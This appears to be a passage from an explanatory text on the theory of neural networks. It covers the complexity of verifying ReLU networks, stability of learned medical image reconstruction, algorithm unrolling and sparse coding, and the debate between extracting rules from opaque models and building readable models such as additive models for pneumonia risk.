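Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any method can verify every network efficiently, even one that avoids checking the patterns one by one. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore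 make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, which is what P = NP means. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input gives an output in a stated range. A verifier faces this question when it looks for a counterexample. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. Each formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". For example:

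(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

The task is to decide whether any choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can imitate each part:

- The network f already computes "or" for two inputs. For three, 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) returns 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- "Not A" is 1 − A.
- For "and", the network adds the clauses' outputs and compares the total with the number of clauses.

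The example becomes a network with output

y = [1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)] + [1 − ReLU(A + B − C − 1)]

At (1, 0, 0) both clauses return 1 and y is 2, so this choice makes the formula true. At (1, 1, 0) the second clause returns 0 and y is 1. The choices that make the formula true are exactly the counterexamples to the claim that y stays below 2.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts fractions. If every variable is 0.5, its negation is also 0.5, so each clause receives a total of 1.5 and returns 1. Every formula would appear to have a solution, including contradictory ones. The proof therefore needs an extra component that rejects fractions.

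Katz and colleagues' first version of this component was faulty. For a tiny number ε, it computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and accepted any result from 0 to ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that this accepts fractions too. With ε = 0.01, for example, x = 0.5 gives 0. They replaced it with

z = ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5

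which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. At x = 0.5 it returns −0.5. Katz and colleagues also repaired the proof in a later version, in a slightly different way.

We can get a single output by adding one z per variable to y. For inputs between 0 and 1, z is never positive and no clause returns more than 1, so the total reaches the number of clauses only when every clause is true and every input is 0 or 1. A formula with m clauses and k variables needs m + 2k ReLU units in one hidden layer, so translating it into a network is quick. Anyone with a fast verifier for all such networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

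To be NP-complete, the problem must also belong to NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself as the evidence, since anyone can run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange noticed a gap in this argument too, because it did not rule out a counterexample with too many digits to write down in polynomial time. They instead used the on/off pattern as evidence, since a linear program can find the counterexample from it.

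The same reasoning shows why proofs tend to be harder to find than counterexamples. A single input can refute a property, but nobody knows how to give short, easily checked evidence for every property that holds.

Verification remains hard in the worst case even for simple networks and small input regions. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even if all weights and biases come from three values (one negative, zero and one positive). *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result to networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any set of inputs that contains an open region, however small.

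These results concern the hardest networks, which mathematicians build from logical formulas. A trained network may be much easier to verify, and Katz and colleagues found that their algorithm could ignore many of the units in practice. But size remains a serious obstacle. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, the networks in the field's annual competition have from a few hundred to a few million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions.

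### What the 2026 refutation changed

If a problem is NP-complete, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P equals NP, but this doesn't establish how much longer than polynomial time it takes. For sharper estimates, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time.

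In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 raised to a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). This exponent eventually grows more slowly than cn for any fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. One of the company's models had found its core algorithm without human input ten days before OpenAI's announcement.

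Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as shown by a reduction from 3-SAT. A polynomial-time verifier for all such networks would therefore prove that P = NP. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, as Fortnow (2026) noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland*.

The finer lower bounds on running time are no longer supported, because they assumed the hypothesis, which is now known to be false. In a September 2026 version of their paper, Froese and colleagues used it to argue that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method. They showed that, under the hypothesis, the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs d when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to the number of layers when d is fixed.

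Fortnow points out that a result doesn't become false when the hypothesis behind it fails, so these bounds may still be true. Froese and colleagues reached theirs by translating the problem of finding a group of k mutually connected points in a graph into a verification problem. That translation remains valid, so a much faster verifier would still give a much faster way to find such groups. But the hypothesis can no longer be used to argue that no such faster way exists.

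Froese and colleagues' other hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis. They proved that verification is NP-hard and also W[1]-hard with respect to d, the number of inputs. W[1]-hardness means that, under a separate assumption that the refutation does not contradict, no algorithm can have a running time that is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. If that assumption holds, verification can become much harder with each added input, even when the network has few inputs.

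The new algorithm also doesn't give engineers a faster verifier. If we ignore the hidden constant and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97n, close to the n for trying every assignment. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's actual settings that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects no version to ever beat the methods in practical SAT solvers, which learn from failed attempts as they search.

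Translating a network into 3-SAT would probably bring a further difficulty, because encoding its additions and multiplications would take a great many true-or-false variables. Problems such as the travelling salesman need too many extra variables when translated into 3-SAT, so the algorithm gives nothing new for them.

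## How mathematicians and signal-processing researchers responded

Image-processing researchers had particular reason to be wary of networks that came without explanation or proof, because their own methods rested on decades of mathematics. Michael Elad's May 2017 essay in *SIAM News*, *Deep, Deep Trouble*, describes their discomfort. Elad is a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel and was then editor-in-chief of a leading imaging journal.

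Elad's example was denoising, or removing random noise from an image. Thousands of papers had approached it with differential equations, wavelets, sparse representations and statistics. In 2012 Harold Burger, Christian Schuler and Stefan Harmeling instead took a large set of clean images, added artificial noise and trained a network to remove the noise. After much tedious tuning, the network beat every denoising algorithm then known.

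Elad wrote that a company that wants clean images should be pleased with a network that removes noise, but researchers had also wanted to understand the images themselves. A good model of images helps with many other problems, and the network did not supply one. Researchers could keep their rigorous methods and accept worse results, adopt neural networks, or look for some combination of the two.

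Elad reported that colleagues felt a mixture of disgust and envy. Some stayed out of the field, while others changed their research plans. Elad chose to work with deep learning but kept looking for elegant mathematics and clear understanding, adding, "Time will tell if we are aiming for the impossible." Elad also conceded that networks had done things researchers had not attempted with the older theory, such as repainting a photograph in the style of a chosen artist.

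### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, complained more broadly that machine learning had become "alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, a major machine learning conference. He said researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others failed, and had no rigorous way to choose between designs. According to *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018), the audience applauded for 40 seconds. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes Rahimi as saying that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that govern health care.

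Yann LeCun of Facebook, who had worked on neural networks long before they were popular, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. His best evidence came from machine learning, where researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, largely because nobody could prove that training would converge, and had worked on methods with proofs instead. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

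This is a good argument against ignoring a method until someone has a theory for it, but a weaker one for relying on it in a hospital, because a useful engine can still explode for reasons its builders don't understand.

Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* agreed that alchemical methods were valuable and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would help newcomers learn. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), published on the website of Rahimi's co-author Benjamin Recht, put better experiments ahead of more theory. It also corrected one of the talk's examples, in which training had failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The cause was an ordinary bug that rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, causing divisions by zero. Two other examples still stood, showing that adding numbers in a different order could lead training to a very different result.

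### Turning an algorithm into a network

LeCun had already helped to develop one kind of network that starts from a theory. In 2010 Karol Gregor and LeCun built a network out of ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which signal-processing researchers use for sparse coding. Sparse coding describes a signal y as a combination of a few items, called atoms, from a dictionary. The atoms are the columns of a matrix A, and x lists how much of each atom to use. The algorithm looks for the x that minimises

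½‖y − Ax‖² + λ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₘ|)

The first part measures how badly the combination fits the signal. The second penalises the amounts used, which drives many of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. ISTA starts from a guess and repeats two steps:

1. Improve the fit. The gradient of the first part is −Aᵀ(y − Ax), so the algorithm moves a little way in the opposite direction, to x + Aᵀ(y − Ax)/L. The constant L has to be large enough to prevent overshooting.
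2. Shrink every amount towards zero by λ/L, and set any amount smaller than that to exactly zero.

If S stands for the shrinking step and I for the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is, multiplying out gives

new x = S((I − AᵀA/L)x + Aᵀy/L)

This is a network layer in which I − AᵀA/L is the weight matrix, Aᵀy/L is the bias, and S is a fixed nonlinear function. If the amounts cannot be negative, S subtracts λ/L and then applies ReLU. Ten rounds of the algorithm make a ten-layer network. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) reviews this construction in detail. Charles prints the weight matrix as AᵀA + I, but the update rule in the same article gives a minus sign.

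Every weight now has a known meaning. The weight between two different atoms is minus their overlap (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries), divided by L. If two atoms are similar, using one reduces how much the network uses the other, because the first already accounts for part of the signal.

We can try this on the three arrows used earlier to illustrate superposition, which stood for three concepts in a layer with only two numbers. Call them a, b and c here, since A is now the matrix. When a and b occurred together, a single ReLU layer gave each a score of 0.5 instead of 1. With L = 1.5 and λ = 0.03, all nine weights in I − AᵀA/L happen to be 1/3, and ISTA, starting from zero and allowing no negative amounts, gives:

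| Layer | Amount of a | Amount of b | Amount of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

Each layer removes some of the interference that the previous one left. The amounts settle at 0.94 because the penalty shrinks them slightly. With a plus sign in the weight matrix, they would grow without limit. Adding layers doesn't help if all three concepts occur together, because they still cancel out.

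Gregor and LeCun also trained the weights on examples. Monga and colleagues report that the trained network, LISTA, reached a given level of performance about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of ISTA. But after training, the weights may no longer equal I − AᵀA/L for any dictionary A. *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging* (2021) lists this as a drawback, since every part of the original algorithm had an explicit physical meaning. This loss of meaning may be avoidable, because in one line of work Monga and colleagues describe, researchers calculated good weights from a formula and found that they could work as well as weights learned entirely from data.

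Unrolled networks can also be small. For removing blur from photographs, Monga and colleagues compare an unrolled network with about 23,000 parameters to a conventional network with 12 million. The unrolled network took 1.5 seconds, the conventional one 10.3, and a traditional iterative algorithm more than 24 minutes. But the approach depends on having a suitable algorithm to unroll. Researchers have good ones for removing blur or reconstructing a scan, where they can write down how the image produced the measurements, but nothing comparable for recognising a pedestrian.

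### What the multilayer sparse model proves

Elad's group worked in the opposite direction, starting from a standard network and asking what kind of images it would suit. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Papyan, Romano and Elad, 2016) assumes that an image X combines a few atoms from a dictionary D₁, in amounts Γ₁. It also assumes that Γ₁ combines a few atoms from a second dictionary D₂, in amounts Γ₂, and so on through the layers. In *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning via Sparse Representations*, Papyan, Romano and colleagues (2018) compare this to describing a human body as atoms, molecules or tissues. When they fitted a three-layer model to handwritten digits, they could build one digit from 209 small strokes and blobs, 47 longer curves or 10 large pieces of digits.

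The simplest way to recover the amounts is to compare the image with every atom and discard weak matches:

- Estimate of Γ₁ = ReLU(D₁ᵀX − β₁)
- Estimate of Γ₂ = ReLU(D₂ᵀ × (estimate of Γ₁) − β₂)

A convolutional network does exactly this calculation if its weights are the transposed dictionaries and its biases are −β₁ and −β₂. The network is then a crude sparse-recovery algorithm, so mathematicians can ask when it succeeds.

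The answers depend on μ, the largest overlap (ignoring sign) between two different atoms of length 1. If each neighbourhood of the image uses fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) atoms, and the same holds in every later layer, only one set of amounts fits the model. With μ = 0.1, for example, up to five atoms may be active in each neighbourhood. For the three arrows, μ is 0.5, so the theorem covers only one active concept. It could not cover two, because a + b and −c are the same signal.

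Papyan, Romano and Elad also proved that a network can find which atoms are active even when the image contains a limited amount of noise. The proof uses a two-sided version of ReLU, which keeps large negative values as well as large positive ones, and requires a stricter condition. With μ = 0.1 and no noise, the network can still find five active atoms if they are equally strong. If the weakest is a tenth as strong as the strongest, the theorem gives no guarantee. Running a full sparse-recovery algorithm such as ISTA within each layer removes this dependence on the atoms' relative strengths, but the bound on the error grows at least 7.5-fold per layer. After ten layers, this worst-case bound is more than 500 million times the original noise, though the actual error may be far smaller.

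The experiments used artificial signals and specially designed filters whose overlaps were at most 0.0043. In a five-layer test, the noise was more than a million times weaker than the signal. The ordinary layer-by-layer calculation still failed to identify the active atoms because their strengths were too uneven. The version with full sparse recovery found them all.

These theorems do not yet explain a trained classifier. They apply to images that fit the model, and they do not involve the correct labels. Papyan and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not cover how training finds the weights or why a network works on new data. Sulam, Papyan and colleagues (2017) also showed, in *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling*, that the filters have to be trained for the model to contain any non-trivial signals. With arbitrary filters, a few active items in a deep layer would usually produce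 many in the layer before it, which breaks the assumption of sparsity.

Elad's group knew they might be seeing their own speciality in the network, the problem Charles compared to a Rorschach test. Papyan and colleagues quote Ron Kimmel, also at the Technion, who likened theories of deep learning to a magic mirror in which every researcher sees himself. The statistician David Donoho added that the mirror also flatters the researcher.

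### Testing learned image reconstruction

Other mathematicians tried to find out how learned methods fail. An MRI scan is faster if the scanner takes fewer measurements, but many different images may then fit the data. A network can learn from past scans which image is most likely. In *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI* (2020), Vegard Antun, Anders Hansen and colleagues tested six such networks, for MRI and for CT scans, in three ways:

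- They searched for a tiny change to the image that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible, much as Szegedy and colleagues had done for classifiers.
- They added small details, such as letters and symbols, to see whether these survived. In a real scan the detail could be a tumour.
- They changed the number of measurements, which should improve the result when it goes up.

Changes that were almost invisible in the original image severely distorted the reconstruction. Some networks blurred or lost the added details, and some produced worse images when given more measurements. The severity varied by network. Conventional sparse-recovery methods handled the same altered data well.

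A small example shows how accuracy can cause instability. Suppose a scanner takes a single measurement, p + 1.01q, of an image with two pixels p and q. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) give measurements of 1 and 1.01. A network that reconstructs both correctly must switch from one image to the other when the measurement changes by 0.01, so noise of that size can produce a completely wrong picture. Another method might return something in between, which would be stable but wrong for both. In their lectures, Antun and Colbrook call taking such cases into account "kernel awareness". The kernel is the set of changes to an image that leave its measurements the same.

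The comparison with conventional methods was slightly unfair to the networks, because the researchers had designed the tiny changes to fool them. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Martin Genzel, Jan Macdonald and Maximilian März designed changes for each method separately. They used total-variation minimisation, a conventional method with proven stability, as the reference. They found that standard networks were resilient to both random noise and deliberately designed changes, without any elaborate defences. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021), Mohammad Zalbagi Darestani, Akshay Chaudhari and Reinhard Heckel found that conventional methods were also vulnerable to changes designed to fool them. Both kinds of method lost similar amounts of quality on images unlike those used to tune them, and methods with better overall quality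 recovered fine details better.

The 2020 tests therefore show that some published networks were dangerously unstable, but not that learned reconstruction must be less stable than the alternatives. The replies also rely on tests rather than proofs, so they can't rule out other failures.

### Stable networks that no algorithm can compute

Proving that a stable and accurate network exists does not settle the matter. In *The Difficulty of Computing Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* (2022), Matthew Colbrook, Antun and Hansen constructed problems for which such a network exists but no training algorithm can find it, however long it runs. For some of these problems, no algorithm can produce a network correct to five digits with a probability above one half. An algorithm can reach four digits but may need arbitrarily many training examples, while three digits need only a limited number.

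A simplified version of the difficulty arises when we look for the p and q that minimise |p| + |q| while satisfying p + tq = 1, where t is very close to 1. The answer is (1, 0) if t is slightly below 1, and almost exactly (0, 1) if t is slightly above. A digital computer can read t to as many decimal places as we like, but always with some rounding error, and at some point it has to stop and answer. If t could still be on either side of 1, any answer will be badly wrong for one of the possibilities. Yet for every t, a correct answer exists, and so does a trivial network that returns it.

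Such problems are constructed to be difficult, and the theorem doesn't show that MRI reconstruction is one of them. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen also gave conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable network. They built such networks, called FIRENETs, by unrolling an optimisation algorithm that restarts at intervals, and proved them stable. Each further digit of accuracy takes roughly the same number of extra layers.

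Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok asked whether a different kind of computer would help in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2025). They compared Turing machines, the standard model of digital computers, with Blum–Shub–Smale machines, which handle exact real numbers. Blum–Shub–Smale machines could in principle provide trustworthy solutions to reconstruction problems under fairly general conditions, while Turing machines could not guarantee them to the same degree. In the example above, a Blum–Shub–Smale machine could check whether t is greater than 1. The researchers treat these machines as a model of analog computing, but physical analog devices are noisy, so the practical benefit is uncertain.

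### Where the debate stands

In *Image Denoising*, Elad, Kawar and Vaksman (2023) recall that about ten years earlier, some researchers had suspected the subject was dead because existing algorithms seemed to have achieved everything possible. Deep learning then outperformed those algorithms. Denoising networks also became the main component of diffusion models, which generate new images by removing noise step by step. The survey describes both tension and synergy between the classical and learned approaches, a milder account than the one Elad gave in 2017.

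Theory has not caught up to the same extent, but it now has a larger place in the field. In March 2026 an IEEE signal-processing magazine published the first part of a special issue on the mathematics of deep learning, which Kutyniok co-edited. In their guest editorial, Balzano, Bruna Estrach and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from algorithms based on known models, such as the physics of a medical scanner, to algorithms based on vast datasets.

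## Rule extraction and models built to be readable

In the 1990s, computer scientists tried to turn trained networks into rules that people could read. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. Their survey sorted the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods work out a rule for each unit from its weights and then combine the rules. Pedagogical methods ignore the weights and fit rules to the network's inputs and outputs.

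We can try both on the small network f, which returns the smaller of 1 and x1 + x2, if we allow only inputs of 0 and 1. A decompositional method might treat each hidden unit as a switch. The first unit comes on when at least one input is 1, and the second when both are. Since the output is the first minus the second, the extracted rule would be that f returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. This rule is wrong at (1, 1), because the first unit returns 2 there and a switch can return only 1. A pedagogical method runs f on all four input pairs, gets 0, 1, 1 and 1, and produces the correct rule, "x1 or x2".

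The S-shaped units common in the 1990s behave more like switches than ReLU units do, so this assumption did less damage then. But Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* points out that the methods that relied on it produced only "and" rules, usually far too many to read. For example, a unit that turns on when at least 5 of its 10 inputs are on needs 252 such rules.

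### How TREPAN works

Craven and Shavlik's own algorithm, TREPAN, is pedagogical. It builds a decision tree, which sorts inputs by asking a series of questions about them:

1. Run the network on the training examples and replace the correct labels with the network's answers. The tree has to imitate the network, including its mistakes.
2. Choose which branch to extend. For each one, multiply the share of inputs that reach its end by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 10% of the inputs and 50% disagreement scores 0.05, so it goes before one with 40% of the inputs and 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04.
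3. Gather at least 1,000 inputs for that branch. If too few training examples reach it, invent inputs that fit all the earlier answers on the branch, and ask the network to label them.
4. Find the single question that best separates the network's answers, then try adding conditions to it. The result has the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".
5. Stop extending a branch once it is 95% certain that at least 95% of its inputs get the same answer from the network. Stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

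Ordinary tree-building algorithms run short of examples further down the tree. The third step avoids this problem, but TREPAN samples each feature of an invented input separately, so it may combine values that never occur together, such as a child's age and an adult's weight.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. They compared its trees with those from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns directly from the data. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which TREPAN's tree and the network agree.

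| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

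The decision trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted from neural networks were smaller and more accurate than C4.5's, but less accurate than the networks. On the promoter task, the tree disagreed with the network in 14.3% of cases, more than the 9.4% that the network got wrong. A larger tree can match a network's predictions more closely, and Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that in some domains high fidelity may require a very large tree.

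The high/low classifier based on f illustrates the conflict. It outputs "low" when x1 + x2 is at most 0.5, so its border is a diagonal line. Each condition in a tree compares one input with a fixed number, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. A tree that outputs "low" when both inputs are below 0.25 uses two conditions and differs from the classifier on 6.25% of the input square. Six conditions can halve that difference, but getting it below 1% with evenly spaced steps of this kind takes 24, while the network needs only two hidden units.

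Checking that extracted rules agree with the network on test cases also leaves other inputs unchecked. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes a method for verifying a rule against the network itself, but according to Craven and Shavlik, Thrun had no way of searching for short rules to verify.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

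In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should not use opaque models for decisions such as parole, even with explanations attached, and should instead use models that are readable from the start.

One of Rudin's arguments applies to trees like TREPAN's. If a second model matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misrepresents the original in the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell which group they are in. The second model may also compute the same outputs in a different way. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate who will be arrested again, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal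 history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

This argument is strong against explanations meant to reproduce a model, but weaker against those that describe only part of its behaviour. For example, the statement "f never exceeds 1" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about f.

Rudin also had practical objections. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge may not realise this. Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does, but a company would struggle to charge for them.

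Rudin called it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the methods Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from using readable models, because these exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct. Rudin accepted that some high-stakes task might require an opaque model, but had not encountered such a task.

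### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A study from the mid-1990s shows what a readable model can reveal. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived.

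A separate rule-learning program found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. But a model that used this pattern to send them home would endanger them. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they did not know what other dangerous patterns the networks might have learned, so they chose logistic regression.

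In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a generalised additive model, which calculates a separate score for each input and adds the scores:

log-odds of death = β₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h₄₆(x₄₆)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving, and β₀ is a constant. Each h is a curve fitted to the data during training, and a doctor can view it as a graph. In logistic regression every curve has to be a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, and a doctor can view each of these terms as a heat map.

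A typical calculation starts from about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. An age of 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else contributes, the total is about −0.85 and the predicted risk is 30%.

The model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Its asthma graph showed the same misleading reduction in risk, which an expert could remove by setting the graph to zero or redrawing it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients received care earlier. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s. Caruana suggests in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the old network had also learned the chest-pain pattern.

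Ordinary testing would not expose these patterns as faults, because the test patients had received the same treatment. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores better on the test if it includes these patterns. The unrepaired model would even suit a health insurer, which needs to know how patients fare with the care they normally receive.

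Repairing the model takes medical judgement. Setting the asthma graph to zero treats asthmatics as average patients, but their risk would be much higher than average without hospital care. If researchers instead removed asthma from the data and retrained the model, it might learn some of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing.

Additive models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model's AUC of 0.783 almost equalled that of the best opaque method, but it had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could not study them all, but could sort them by their effect on one patient's predicted risk and read the first few.

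### Breiman's case for accuracy first

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, had given nearly the opposite advice: "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why." Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. An estimated 98% assumed that a particular kind of equation described how nature had produced their data, and the rest accepted whatever algorithm predicted best.

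Breiman objected to the first culture because a readable model that fits badly gives a clear but wrong picture of the world. Even a model that fits well may not show which variables matter. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and many of the resulting equations may be almost equally accurate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

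Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Using a forest instead of a single tree reduced the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin used the Rashomon effect to argue for readable models. If many different models predict about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin expects this when outcomes are noisy, because no model can predict chance events. Breiman also built his single trees with a 1984 algorithm that does not search for the best tree overall, whereas modern computers can often find a small tree that is much more accurate. The diabetes result fits Rudin's account. But in Breiman's breast cancer data the forest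 cut the error rate from 5.9% to 2.9%, so an opaque model can still be more accurate on medical data, at least compared with a tree of that older kind.

Rudin agrees that complex networks dominate in vision and language, where the correct answer seldom depends on chance. Additive models struggle there because many inputs interact. Without pair terms, an additive model cannot represent even f. If changing either input from 0 to 1 adds 1, changing both must add 2, but f returns 1 at (1, 1). A single pair term fixes this, but a handwritten digit depends on dozens of pixels together, and a 28-by-28 image already has 306,936 pairs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy when many inputs interact but remain competitive on tabular data (data in rows and columns). Raw sound and text present the same problem as images, since one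 sample of a sound wave or one word means little without its neighbours. Unrolled algorithms give image networks some readable structure, but only for tasks that already have a suitable algorithm.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent results on tabular data partly support Rudin. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested an additive model with pairs on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. They also tested it on regions of the data left out of training. On 18 of 22 datasets, its performance fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading opaque method that combines many trees, although two datasets accounted for more than half of the average advantage. The model includes every pair of inputs, however, so with 50 inputs a reader would have to read 1,225 heat maps.

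Linear models did much worse on TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark of 51 datasets. In one leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), the best linear entry won only 19% of its comparisons with other methods. On average, the most accurate method for each dataset had an error 34% lower than that entry's, in relative terms (a fall from 3% to 2% would count as 33%). Opaque networks led the separate leaderboard for predicting quantities, where Kumo-Tabular won 98% of its comparisons.

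*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at classification. The study can help someone choose among readable models, but it didn't compare them with opaque ones.

Other researchers have tried to make the networks themselves readable. *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to turn a network's hidden values into features that people can describe. The following scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight, for four of its seven datasets:

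| Dataset | XNNTab | Ordinary network | XGBoost (many trees) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.782 |
| CR | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.701 |
| CO | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.476 |
| CA | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.358 |

XNNTab stayed within 0.01 of the ordinary network on all seven datasets, so making the network readable barely reduced its performance. Choosing a network over XGBoost reduced performance more, since XGBoost did better on six of the seven. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) also found little loss of accuracy with NAMformer, a transformer designed to show the separate effect of each input.

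### Certification instead of explanation

*Certifiable AI* (Landgrebe, 2022) argues that researchers have changed the meaning of "explanation". Landgrebe uses the word for a causal account of how a model turns an input into an output, as exact as Maxwell's equations are for electromagnetic fields, and considers such an account impossible for networks with millions of interacting terms. Researchers instead offer interpretations, which give readers a subjective sense of what a model is doing, though people from similar backgrounds may agree on one. Landgrebe counts even the statistics of a regression model as interpretations, because removing one variable changes the scores of the others.

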